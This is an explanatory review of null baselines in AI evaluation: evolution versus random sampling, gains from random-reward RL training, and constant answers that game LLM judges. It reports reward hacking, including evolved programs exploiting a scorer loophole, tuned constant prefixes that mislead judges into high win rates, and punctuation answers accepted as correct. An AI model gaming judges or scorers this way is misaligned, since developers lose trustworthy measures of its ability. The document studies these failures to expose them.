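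Removing invalid programs had a much larger effect. Before the researchers checked the winners, AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as sampling on database transactions, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, explains that the scorer checked for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones. With a check for completeness, the ratio fell to 1.02. Keeping that program in the comparison would have raised the average of the 15 ratios at equal proposals from 1.09 to about 1.35.

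Evolution can make such loopholes more prominent because it builds on whatever scores highest. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same trick. Evaluators therefore have to check the winners from both the search and random sampling by the same rules before they attribute a gain to the search.

### How small is a 5% lead?

A ratio of raw scores depends on where the scale starts, as with the scores for doing nothing. AlphaEvolve raised the record for a circle-packing task from 2.634 to 2.63586, or about 0.07%. A 4% lead on that task is dozens of times larger and may separate a record from an ordinary packing, although the same percentage might be trivial for a scheduler.

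Evolution's leads at equal tokens may also be underestimates. The random sample had only 8,000 programs, so the comparison stopped at about a fifth of the tokens that evolution used. At that point evolution was still improving and random sampling had nearly stopped improving, so a larger budget would probably have favoured evolution.

Evolution's lead on a task also depends on which language model writes the programs, so a claim that a task favors evolution has to name the model. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and by 1% to 7% on circle packing, much as before. But with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by 53% to 59% on the broadcasting task, where GPT-5 mini had produced almost a tie. The average ratio over the three systems tasks was 1.30 at equal tokens.

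### Choosing the unit and the size of the budget

Tokens are a better unit than proposals for comparing compute, but providers charge different prices for input and output tokens. *TurboEvolve* (2026) reports comparisons matched on each separately. With input tokens matched, a method called PartEvo scored slightly better than a control that asks for one candidate per call (0.350 against 0.353, where lower is better). With output tokens matched, PartEvo did much worse than the control (0.385 against 0.350).

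Matching budgets in dollars accounts for these prices and for the use of cheaper models. In the $20 comparison, ShinkaEvolve's programs cost slightly less on average than independent samples, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve sometimes used cheaper Gemini models. The sixfold difference in the token study therefore does not always hold.

If testing a candidate takes more resources than writing it, the budget should count evaluations. *What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) studies software settings, where each evaluation may require running a slow program. SynthCore, an existing method, normally measures more than 48 settings per trial. When limited to about 26, it reached the best statistical rank on 23 of 49 datasets, while a simple method that uses no language model did so on 32. Time can also be the limit. Independent samples can run in parallel, so sampling took one to three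 hours per mathematical problem in Gideoni and colleagues' tests, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

Even once the unit is chosen, the winner can depend on the size of the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues compared the three evolutionary methods after a single run and after the best of 40. On the broadcasting task, EvoX came last after one run and first after 40. The best way to divide a budget also varied by method. With a tenth of the full budget on the scheduling task, EvoX did best with 4 long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. Plotting the best score against the budget shows these reversals, which a comparison at one budget would miss.

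### A radio network where feedback helped

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports better results for evolution. Its programs divide a mobile network's capacity among five services. Four have guaranteed speeds, and the fifth gets whatever capacity is left. The four guarantees need at least 80 points of capacity, but the program can assign them at most 70. Signals also fade at different times, so the program has to keep choosing which guarantees to meet.

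The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran each method ten times, with 64 proposals per run. Prompting alone drew 64 independent programs. Evolution drew 16 and then made 48 revisions, in 12 rounds of four. Each revision prompt contained one of the four best programs, its score, and a summary of how it had performed. Prompting alone improved little after the first few draws, while evolution kept improving.

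| Method | Mean score on 200 new signal patterns (standard deviation across runs) |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.158 (0.160) |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 (0.192) |
| Hand-written expert rule | 0.613 |
| Evolution starting from the expert rule | 0.677 (0.045) |

Evolution from scratch leads prompting alone by 0.169, about 2.1 standard errors if the runs are independent. The lead is probably real, but the budgets match only in the number of proposals. If each revision used six times as many tokens as a sample, as in the token study, an evolutionary run would use as many tokens as 16 + 6 × 48 = 304 samples. The actual difference is likely to be smaller because each revision prompt contains only one earlier program. Prompting alone levelled off, which suggests that extra samples would help only slowly, as expected for the best of N draws, but Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari didn't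 test a larger sample.

Both methods did much worse than the expert rule, so an operator would prefer the rule. The rule's author knew the formula relating signal quality to speed, which the prompt didn't include. Starting evolution from the rule produced the best result in the table, but this method used the expert's knowledge as well as feedback.

A smaller experiment in the same study had only one guaranteed service. A good program had to recognize when the signal was too weak to meet the guarantee and release the capacity for other users. Under one wording of the prompt, 13 of 20 initial programs included a release rule, but no wording led the language model to set the threshold correctly, because the right threshold depended on the simulator and could be found only from the simulator's scores. None of 144 independent programs beat a fixed division of capacity, which scored 0.930. Evolution,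 which used feedback from the simulator, found a program that scored 0.940.

Even after 144 failures, sampling could have a success rate of up to about 2% per program, in which case a few hundred more samples might have produced a success.

### Tasks that reward feedback

Feedback should help most when a good program needs several improvements and the score rises after each one. Suppose a solution needs m changes, and each has a 10% chance of appearing in any new program. Independent sampling must produce all of them in the same program, which takes 10ᵐ attempts on average. A search that keeps each change once it appears and then looks for the next needs about 10m proposals. The last column assumes that each proposal uses as much of the budget as six samples.

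| Changes needed | Independent samples | Search proposals | Cost of search, in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 180 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 | 240 |

Random sampling needs a much smaller budget than the search when one change is enough, and the two methods need about the same budget for two changes. With four changes, the search needs about one fortieth of the budget that sampling does. This advantage depends on the score reflecting partial progress. If the score stays at zero until all four changes are present, the search has no basis for choosing which programs to keep, so it guesses blindly and uses six times the budget that sampling would.

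Oved and colleagues similarly explain their Heilbronn result by saying that revising a good arrangement of points keeps improving it, while on their other tasks a new program is almost as good as a revised one. Gideoni and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the Heilbronn problem was also where independent sampling fell furthest behind ShinkaEvolve in percentage terms. But sequential sampling did better than ShinkaEvolve on that problem without preferring high-scoring examples, so feedback can help on a task even when a complicated search isn't needed.

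A more capable model can also shorten the path by making several of the changes in its first attempt. This may partly explain why independent samples did so badly with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and much better with the models of 2026. However, the studies used different tasks, and search's large leads with Gemini 2.5 Flash show that newer models haven't removed the need for search everywhere.

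## Does training with a random reward produce the same gain?

A random reward removes feedback from training, just as independent sampling removes it from a search for programs. The developer repeats the training run but rewards outputs by coin flip. If the model still improves, the improvement can't have come from information in the reward about which outputs were good.

In 2025, researchers found that a language model's score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Several teams have since tried to explain this result but disagree about the cause.

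### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program, called the verifier, might compare the final number in a response with an answer key. It gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The most common way to turn these rewards into changes in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One round works as follows:

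1. The model writes a group of G responses to the same question. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. The verifier gives each response i a reward rᵢ.
3. The training program converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how each response did compared with the rest of its group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that every token in a response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in a response with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

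Suppose one of four responses is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

### Why a random reward has no average direction

Leaving aside one refinement of GRPO, the change in the weights is proportional to

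g = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the question, yᵢ is a response, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction of weight change that makes that response more likely. With a fair coin, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 are as likely as 0, 1, 1, 1. These two outcomes give each response opposite advantages, so they move the weights in opposite directions. The average of g over all possible coin flips is therefore zero, whatever the responses contain.

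Training with a random reward shouldn't improve a model just because the model is already good. Most of the responses that happen to earn a reward are correct, but so are most of the responses that miss it, and training makes the unrewarded ones less likely.

An average of zero doesn't keep the model still. Each round moves the weights in some direction, so a training run is a random walk that can end at a better or a worse model. The average behaviour of many runs can also drift. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, calculate that a step of size η changes the expected value of a smooth measure of behaviour, f, by about

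(η²/2) tr(∇²f · C)

where C is the covariance of g and ∇²f describes how f curves. If you stand at the bottom of a valley, a step in any direction takes you uphill. In the same way, random steps raise f on average where it curves upwards and lower it where it curves downwards. The formula doesn't predict which will happen to a model's test score, so it allows for a gain but gives no reason to expect one.

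### How clipping breaks the symmetry

The refinement is called clipping. GRPO usually collects a batch of responses and then updates the weights several times. After the first update, the current model differs from the one that wrote the responses. Let R be the probability that the current model gives a token divided by the probability that the old model gave it. GRPO tries to maximize

min( R·A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

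where clip() replaces any R outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. A positive advantage stops pushing a token's probability up once R passes 1.2, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once R falls below 0.8.

Under a random reward, upward and downward pushes cancel on average while R is between the clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes but leaves the downward ones, so the average push is down. Below 0.8, clipping removes the downward pushes instead, so the average push is up.

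*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this affects common and rare tokens differently. The downward push begins only when a token's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, while a token with an old probability of 0.02 only has to reach 0.024. Over many rounds, the model may therefore do more of what it already tended to do.

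### The result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, with five different rewards. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy before this training was 49.4%.

| Reward | When a response earns it | Gain after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its answer matches the answer key | 29.1 |
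| Majority vote | Its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Its answer matches a wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Randomly rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses also produced similar gains eventually. Rewarding none of them had no effect, as expected, because every advantage was then zero. The gain therefore requires the random updates and isn't an artifact of running the training software.

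The same random reward rarely helped models from other families. Shao and colleagues tested it on versions of Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 and found little or no gain, and sometimes a loss. The OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards.

### Clipping and the Python habit

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code when solving problems. Before the training, 65% of its responses contained such code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

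The increase in responses containing code can account for about half of the gain. If 95.6% of responses contained code and the accuracy of each type of response stayed the same, the overall score would be 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0, or about 59.5%, which is 10 points above the start. The rest would have to come from higher accuracy within one or both types. Shao and colleagues mention that the training can also reduce repetition.

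The habit of writing code also helps explain why the other models didn't benefit. Llama and the base OLMo model never wrote code. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo wrote it in 98% of responses, but its accuracy was 21% with code and 40% without, so strengthening the habit would not help.

To test whether clipping was responsible, the researchers removed it in three ways. Random rewards then gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps. However, two of the methods changed the batch sizes so that the model was updated only once per batch. This cut the number of updates to an eighth, which by itself would shorten the random walk. The third method removed clipping from the code, and the results varied greatly between runs, with some reaching high scores. Clipping may make the gain more reliable, but these runs suggest that it isn't essential.

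Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. They derive an upper limit on how much clipping can change the training objective for one response, and show that this limit shrinks towards zero as the step size does. In their account, clipping makes the model more confident in its usual responses, but this alone doesn't make it more accurate.

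The upper limit is weaker evidence than it looks, because small pushes in a constant direction add up over hundreds of steps, while random pushes mostly cancel. Mao and colleagues offer more direct evidence that clipping is not necessary for the gains. In one group of 55 training runs, gains occurred even though they recorded no step at which a token's R left the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

### Did the model already know the test?

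MATH-500 was public before Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models, so the models may have learned some of the answers from web pages. Random rewards might then encourage them to recall those answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue.

| Model and test | Completed the problem word for word | Gave the right answer |
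|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Some endings are easy to guess, so Llama serves as a null model here. Given 80% of the text, it completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems. But guessing can't explain Qwen's 54.6%, because Llama completed only 3.8% when given the same text as Qwen. Qwen's advantage also disappears on the version of LiveMathBench in the table, which dates from May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5. The results leave little doubt that Qwen's training data contained many of the MATH-500 problems.

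To test whether recall caused the gain from random rewards, Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic expressions that it could not have seen. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made the training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 come from recall.

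Their test is newer than MATH-500, but it also uses long calculations with fractions and powers instead of questions in words, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might not help there. Shao and colleagues also note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy when someone changes the numbers in familiar problems, which would not happen if it were simply recalling answers.

Results on the AIME, a difficult American school math competition, are more consistent with memory playing a role. On the 2024 problems, correct rewards raised the model's score by 15.3 points and random rewards raised it by 10.2. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the training data of every model in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so these comparisons are imprecise even with eight attempts per problem.

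*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals and argues that training with spurious rewards switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. According to Mao and colleagues, the study also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench and tentatively attributed them to better formatting or unused ability. Memory is therefore a good explanation for part of the MATH-500 gain, but even its supporters need another explanation for the rest.

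### Was the starting score too low?

A gain also looks larger if the evaluation understates the model's ability before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this objection to seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a method credited with improving reasoning should at least beat prompt improvements that require no training, such as adding a few worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

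The starting score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends heavily on the prompt. Shao and colleagues raised it from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, by making every response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4% improvement over the default prompt from a prompt unrelated to the task. If that figure is in percentage points, like their others, the irrelevant prompt raised the score almost as much as training with random rewards did.

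Wu and colleagues found a likely reason. The usual evaluation wraps each question in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The base Qwen models had not been trained on this template, so using it lowered their scores considerably. When they repeated the reinforcement learning experiment, most of the apparent gain only restored the score the model already had without the template.

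A model's starting score can differ even more between studies. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, started at 41.6% on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiments. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the same model started at 4.82% and rose to 72.02%, even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions. With no reversals, it reached 75.85%. More than half of the rise could be ability that the model already showed in Shao and colleagues' evaluation.

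The random-reward result is meaningful despite this objection, because training made the model answer more questions correctly under the same prompt. But a developer who could have gotten most of the gain by editing the prompt should not describe that gain as new reasoning ability.

### Other algorithms and other models

If the gain comes from a feature of GRPO, a simpler algorithm shouldn't produce it. Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that scores stayed flat when they used plain policy gradients with random rewards. They attribute the reported gains to shortcuts in the training algorithm and flaws in the evaluation. Chen and colleagues report that random rewards gave no consistent improvement in their experiments and sometimes made models worse.

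Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, as well as in Qwen-Math. If these results hold, neither the Python habit nor contamination of the Qwen data can fully explain the gains.

They propose that the model's accuracy matters. If 14 of a group's 16 responses are correct, random rewards can encourage at most 2 wrong responses. If only 4 are correct, random rewards can encourage up to 12 wrong ones. Random rewards should therefore damage an accurate model less, which leaves more room for a net improvement. Their experiments included distilled models, which learn from the outputs of stronger models, and that may be why some Llama models gained in their tests but not in Shao and colleagues'.

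Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, treat the dispute as unresolved. More than one explanation could be correct. A random walk could uncover a habit in one model and a memorized answer in another, and clipping could affect how often either happens.

### Random rewards as a probe of OLMo

Mao and colleagues used random-reward training to study how a model develops. They worked with OLMo-2-1124-7B, whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from throughout its training. The first phase, pre-training, used mostly web text. The second, mid-training, used a more selective mixture that included school mathematics problems.

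For the main test, the researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and reserved 200 for evaluation. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps with four responses per question, running correct rewards four times and random rewards eight times. They describe three stages:

- *Dormant.* After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither reward helped. The average gain was 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
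- *Receptive.* At the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model started at 2.5%. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3.
- *Autodidactic*, or self-taught. After another 5 billion tokens, now in mid-training, the model started at 13.5%. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average.

The last average combines two very different outcomes. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Given the overall average, the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, so they gained little or nothing. A researcher who did only one run would have had an even chance of missing the effect. The earlier finding that random rewards don't help OLMo may therefore depend on the checkpoint, the test and the number of runs.

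The third stage was also unstable. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The checkpoint in the list had the largest gain, so selection probably exaggerates its figure.

Because the problems were new, the model could not have memorized their answers. But it had seen similar ones in mid-training, so the experiment does not rule out that training strengthened a familiar method. The change could also be superficial, since some runs may have gained by learning to reach an answer within the 96-token response limit. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned only a more reliable way to produce answers it could already work out.

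They ran two more experiments to find out what the gain depends on. In the first, they saved responses from two checkpoints, one at the end of pre-training and one early in mid-training. They then trained both checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
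|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of responses. Within each set, the same wrong answers earned rewards for both checkpoints, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference between the checkpoints. It could still help explain why both did better with the more accurate responses from mid-training.

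In the second experiment, the researchers took a checkpoint with a starting accuracy of 20.5% and replaced each training question with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. One of the 32 runs reached 68.5% on real problems. When they replaced the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23% in another 32 runs. The instruction was apparently enough to bring out mathematical behaviour, which the random updates then strengthened. A random reward therefore removes information about which responses are correct, but not the information in the prompt.

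Mao and colleagues' comparison between correct and random rewards isn't perfectly matched, because only the random-reward runs included an extra term in the training objective. This term lowers the probability of whatever the model has just written, whether or not it is correct. It can't teach the model the answers, but it can make the average update nonzero, so some of the effect may come from this term and not from the random rewards.

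### Dividing the gain between the reward and the rest of training

On MATH-500, correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 78.5% and random rewards took it to 70.8%. By the subtraction used for other null models, 7.7 points of the gain came from the information in the correct reward, and the remaining 21.4 didn't require it. If we treat the two results as independent samples of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so chance variation in the questions probably doesn't explain the difference. This standard error leaves out variation between training runs, which the OLMo results suggest can be large.

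The share of the gain that random rewards reproduce depends on the starting score. With the default prompt, random rewards add 21.4 points and correct rewards add 29.1, so the share is 74%. Measured from the 64.4% that the Python sentence achieved without training, the gains are 6.4 and 14.1 points, and the share falls to 45%. The difference between the two gains is 7.7 points in both cases, so it is the better figure to report.

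Comparing a new method with a random reward can also reverse the conclusion about whether the method works. The format reward raised accuracy by 13.8 points over the untrained model, but it did 7.6 points worse than random rewards, so its gain is no evidence that rewarding the right format is useful. Shao and colleagues found a similar problem with two published methods that use little or no answer data. Both worked well on Qwen models, but with few exceptions they didn't improve the other model families.

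The 21.4-point gain from random rewards may not be the same improvement as the first 21.4 points gained from correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code more and more often when trained with random rewards. With correct rewards, it also wrote code more often at first, but then less often as it became better at solving problems in words. The two models may have reached similar scores partly by different means, and we can't tell how much those means overlap by subtracting one score from the other.

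A gain under random rewards can still be real. In the revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* (February 2026), Shao and colleagues warn that such gains on Qwen models may not reflect "genuine capability improvements", which is a fair warning about a test the model has partly memorized. But the best OLMo runs went from 13.5% to more than 59% on new problems, and a model that solves four times as many new problems is more useful, whatever caused the change. The random reward does rule out the claim that the model improved because the training identified its correct answers.

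Correct rewards can still be essential. At the end of OLMo's pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3, so nearly all of the gain depended on knowing which answers were right. Wu and colleagues found the same for Qwen, the model whose results started the dispute, when they tested it on new arithmetic problems. How much the gain depends on correct rewards therefore has to be measured separately for each combination of model and task.

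## Can a constant answer win the evaluation?

A constant answer is the same for every question, so any credit it earns comes from how the evaluator scores answers. Zheng, Pang and colleagues tried constant answers on popular chatbot tests in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024). Plain ones scored almost nothing, but one they had tuned against the evaluator matched or beat the best models of the time.

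### How a language model judges answers

Many chatbot requests, such as writing a cover letter, have no single correct answer that a program can check. People can compare the answers, but collecting enough votes on a new model usually takes weeks or months. Developers therefore often use a strong language model as the judge. They insert the question and the answers into a fixed prompt, and the judge returns a verdict.

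On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares two answers to each of 805 questions, one from the tested model and one from a reference model. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 Preview, an OpenAI model from November 2023, was both the judge and the reference. The judge makes similar comparisons on Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 questions and uses an older GPT-4 as the reference. On MT-Bench, which has 80 questions and no reference model, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

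The win rate is the share of comparisons that the model under test wins. AlpacaEval calculates it from the judge's probabilities:

W = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

Here n is the number of questions and pᵢ is the judge's probability that the tested model's answer to question i is the better one. A model exactly as good as the reference gets 50%, and so would every model if the judge guessed at random.

Judges tend to favor long answers. When Zheng and colleagues compared judges with human annotators, GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 68% of the time and people did so 64% of the time. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer may contain more useful information, but it also means that a developer can raise the win rate by making a model wordier. Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate in 2024 to remove this effect. In outline, it fits a statistical model to the judge's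 verdicts:

P(win) = σ(a + b + c)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. The term a represents the tested model's overall strength compared with the reference, b the effect of the difference in length, and c the difficulty of each question. The evaluator sets b to 0 and averages the resulting probabilities. For example, if a and c are 0 and long answers give b = 0.4, the raw win rate is about 60% and the length-controlled win rate is 50%. If short answers give b = −0.4, the correction raises the win rate from about 40% to 50%.

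### The plain constant and the tuned constant

Zheng and colleagues first tried constant answers meant to persuade the judge, such as "Pick me!" and claims to be accurate, relevant and complete. On AlpacaEval, the judge gave them win rates below 1%. Human annotators would have given them zero, because none addressed the question.

The researchers then wrote a constant answer that exploits the layout of the judge's prompt to make the judge misidentify the texts it is comparing. They added a prefix and improved it by random search, keeping changes that made the judge more likely to choose the answer.

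| Entry | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain constant answers | below 1% | – | – | – |
| Constant that exploits the prompt layout | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| The same, tuned by random search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified model, October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6 | 8.96 |

The constant answer won most clearly on AlpacaEval, where it beat the best verified model by 29 points. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the two effectively tied, since the 0.4-point lead is well within the margin of error. The constant answer's MT-Bench score covers only the first turn of each conversation.

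AlpacaEval's length correction made the problem worse, adding 9.6 points to the tuned constant answer's win rate and 17.3 points to the untuned version's. Zheng and colleagues attribute these increases to the answers' short length. The correction raises a short answer's score to offset the judge's preference for long ones, even if the short answer contains nothing useful.

### What the two kinds of constant measure

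The score of an untuned constant answer shows how much credit the evaluator gives a policy that makes no attempt to answer. On AlpacaEval it was less than 1%, so subtracting it would hardly change any model's score.

A constant answer tuned against the judge measures how far someone can raise the score without any ability to answer questions, but it makes a poor zero point. If an evaluator set zero at the constant's score of 86.5%, the best verified model, at 57.5%, would get a normalized score of (57.5 − 86.5) / (100 − 86.5), or about −2.1, even though it, unlike the constant, answered the questions. The 86.5% is also only a lower limit on what tuning can achieve, since a longer search or a better trick might have found a higher-scoring answer.

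The tuned answer's high score shows that a high win rate alone can't rule out cheating. It doesn't show that ordinary entrants cheated, because the tuned answer was itself optimized to win. An evaluator who suspects an entrant can read its answers, or shuffle them so that the judge sees each answer beside the wrong question. A model that earned its score by answering the questions should then lose almost every comparison, while a constant answer would score the same as before.

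Some entrants could fall between these cases. When Zheng and colleagues attached their tuned text to ordinary answers from GPT-3.5, the win rate rose above 90%. Such an entrant answers the questions, but its score is weak evidence of how well it answers them. Developers can also exploit a judge unintentionally, for example by training a model on preferences that reward length or a particular style.

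Untuned and tuned constants differ only in degree. A researcher who writes dozens of constants and reports the highest-scoring one has applied some optimization pressure, so evaluators should report the number tried for untuned constants too.

### Why a low score for plain constants is not enough

A judge can reject untuned constant answers and still be easy to exploit. Zheng and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval experiment with two Llama 3 models as judges. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the same GPT-4 reference.

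| Entry | Judge: Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Judge: Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering normally | 48.1% | 30.5% |
| Constant answer before random search | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Constant tuned on public questions | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| Constant tuned on the test questions | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The larger Llama model agreed with the majority of human annotators 68.8% of the time, about as often as GPT-4. That agreement was measured on ordinary answers, so it may not hold for answers designed to mislead the judge.

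The higher scores in this table don't prove that the Llama judges are weaker than GPT-4. The random search had 8,192 steps for the Llama judges and only 384 for GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. A fair comparison of how well the judges resist tuning would need the same number of search steps for each.

New test questions wouldn't solve the problem either, because they remove the effect of luck but leave the weakness in the judge. The researchers treated AlpacaEval's questions as private and tuned the prefix on a few questions from a public collection. With the smaller Llama judge, tuning on the test questions themselves added only 4.4 points, so most of the score came from a method that works on questions in general.

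### A colon that passes as a correct answer

Some judges mark answers right or wrong instead of choosing between two. For these judges, the score of a constant answer that is never correct is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten very short constants on several judges and sets of questions. GPT-4o accepted answers made only of punctuation, such as a colon, at rates of up to 35%. The study also found errors with Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

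The 35% is a worst case among many combinations, but reaching it required no search against the judge. It matters most if a developer uses the judge to reward a policy in training. On a set of questions where the judge accepts a colon 35% of the time, a policy that solves only 30% could earn more reward by always answering with a colon. Further training would then raise the policy's measured score while making the policy worse.

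*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested judges with a range of attacks and found that their resistance also varied substantially between prompt templates. A test of a judge under one prompt therefore may not apply to the same judge under another prompt.

### Credit for an empty submission

An evaluator without a language model can make the same mistake. The do-nothing agent on tau-bench passes tasks whose correct outcome is no change, but on ComtradeBench, the trade-records benchmark, an empty submission is always wrong. Zhang and colleagues traced its score of 0.648 to the fixed rubric, which awards up to 100 points:

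| Part of the rubric | Points for the empty submission | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 18.0 | 30 |
| Completeness | 15.0 | 15 |
| Coping with faults | 15.0 | 15 |
| Efficiency | 7.5 | 15 |
| Data quality | 5.0 | 15 |
| Activity log | 4.3 | 10 |

The rubric never compares the agent's records with the true ones. Its correctness score depends partly on whether the number of records matches the number the agent declared, and an agent gets credit for coping with faults if it writes in its log that it retried a request. Correct records with a contradictory description lost 0.398, while entirely invented records with a consistent description lost nothing.

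Real agents can get this credit without trying to cheat. In all 30 runs of a task that required removing duplicate records, GPT-4o first requested page 0 from a service whose pages start at 1. In 14 runs it corrected the mistake and submitted perfect records. In the other 16 it repeated the request, gave up and submitted an empty but properly formatted file, along with a log that accurately recorded the failure.

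Zhang and colleagues also found that, in the original setup, a fixed program surrounding the language model retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100 across the benchmark, while agents built on Kimi and Claude scored 97.5 each. The script is a null model for the language model's contribution, and its score shows that the language model added very little, if anything.

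The researchers therefore tried a new scorer, which compared the submitted records with the true ones, and a new surrounding program, which left every important decision to the language model. The table gives results for the duplicates task, each averaged over five runs. All seven models tested got the same scores when the fixed program was in control, so they share one row. The other rows show four of the seven models making the decisions themselves.

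| In control | Score by the rubric | Score by the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program, with any of the seven models | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Changing only the scorer would have left every model tied at 1.000, because the fixed program submitted the same correct records for all of them. A change to the surrounding program alone would have separated the models, but Llama would still have received more than half marks with no correct records. An empty submission can expose the fault in the rubric, but the script was needed to expose the fault in the surrounding program.

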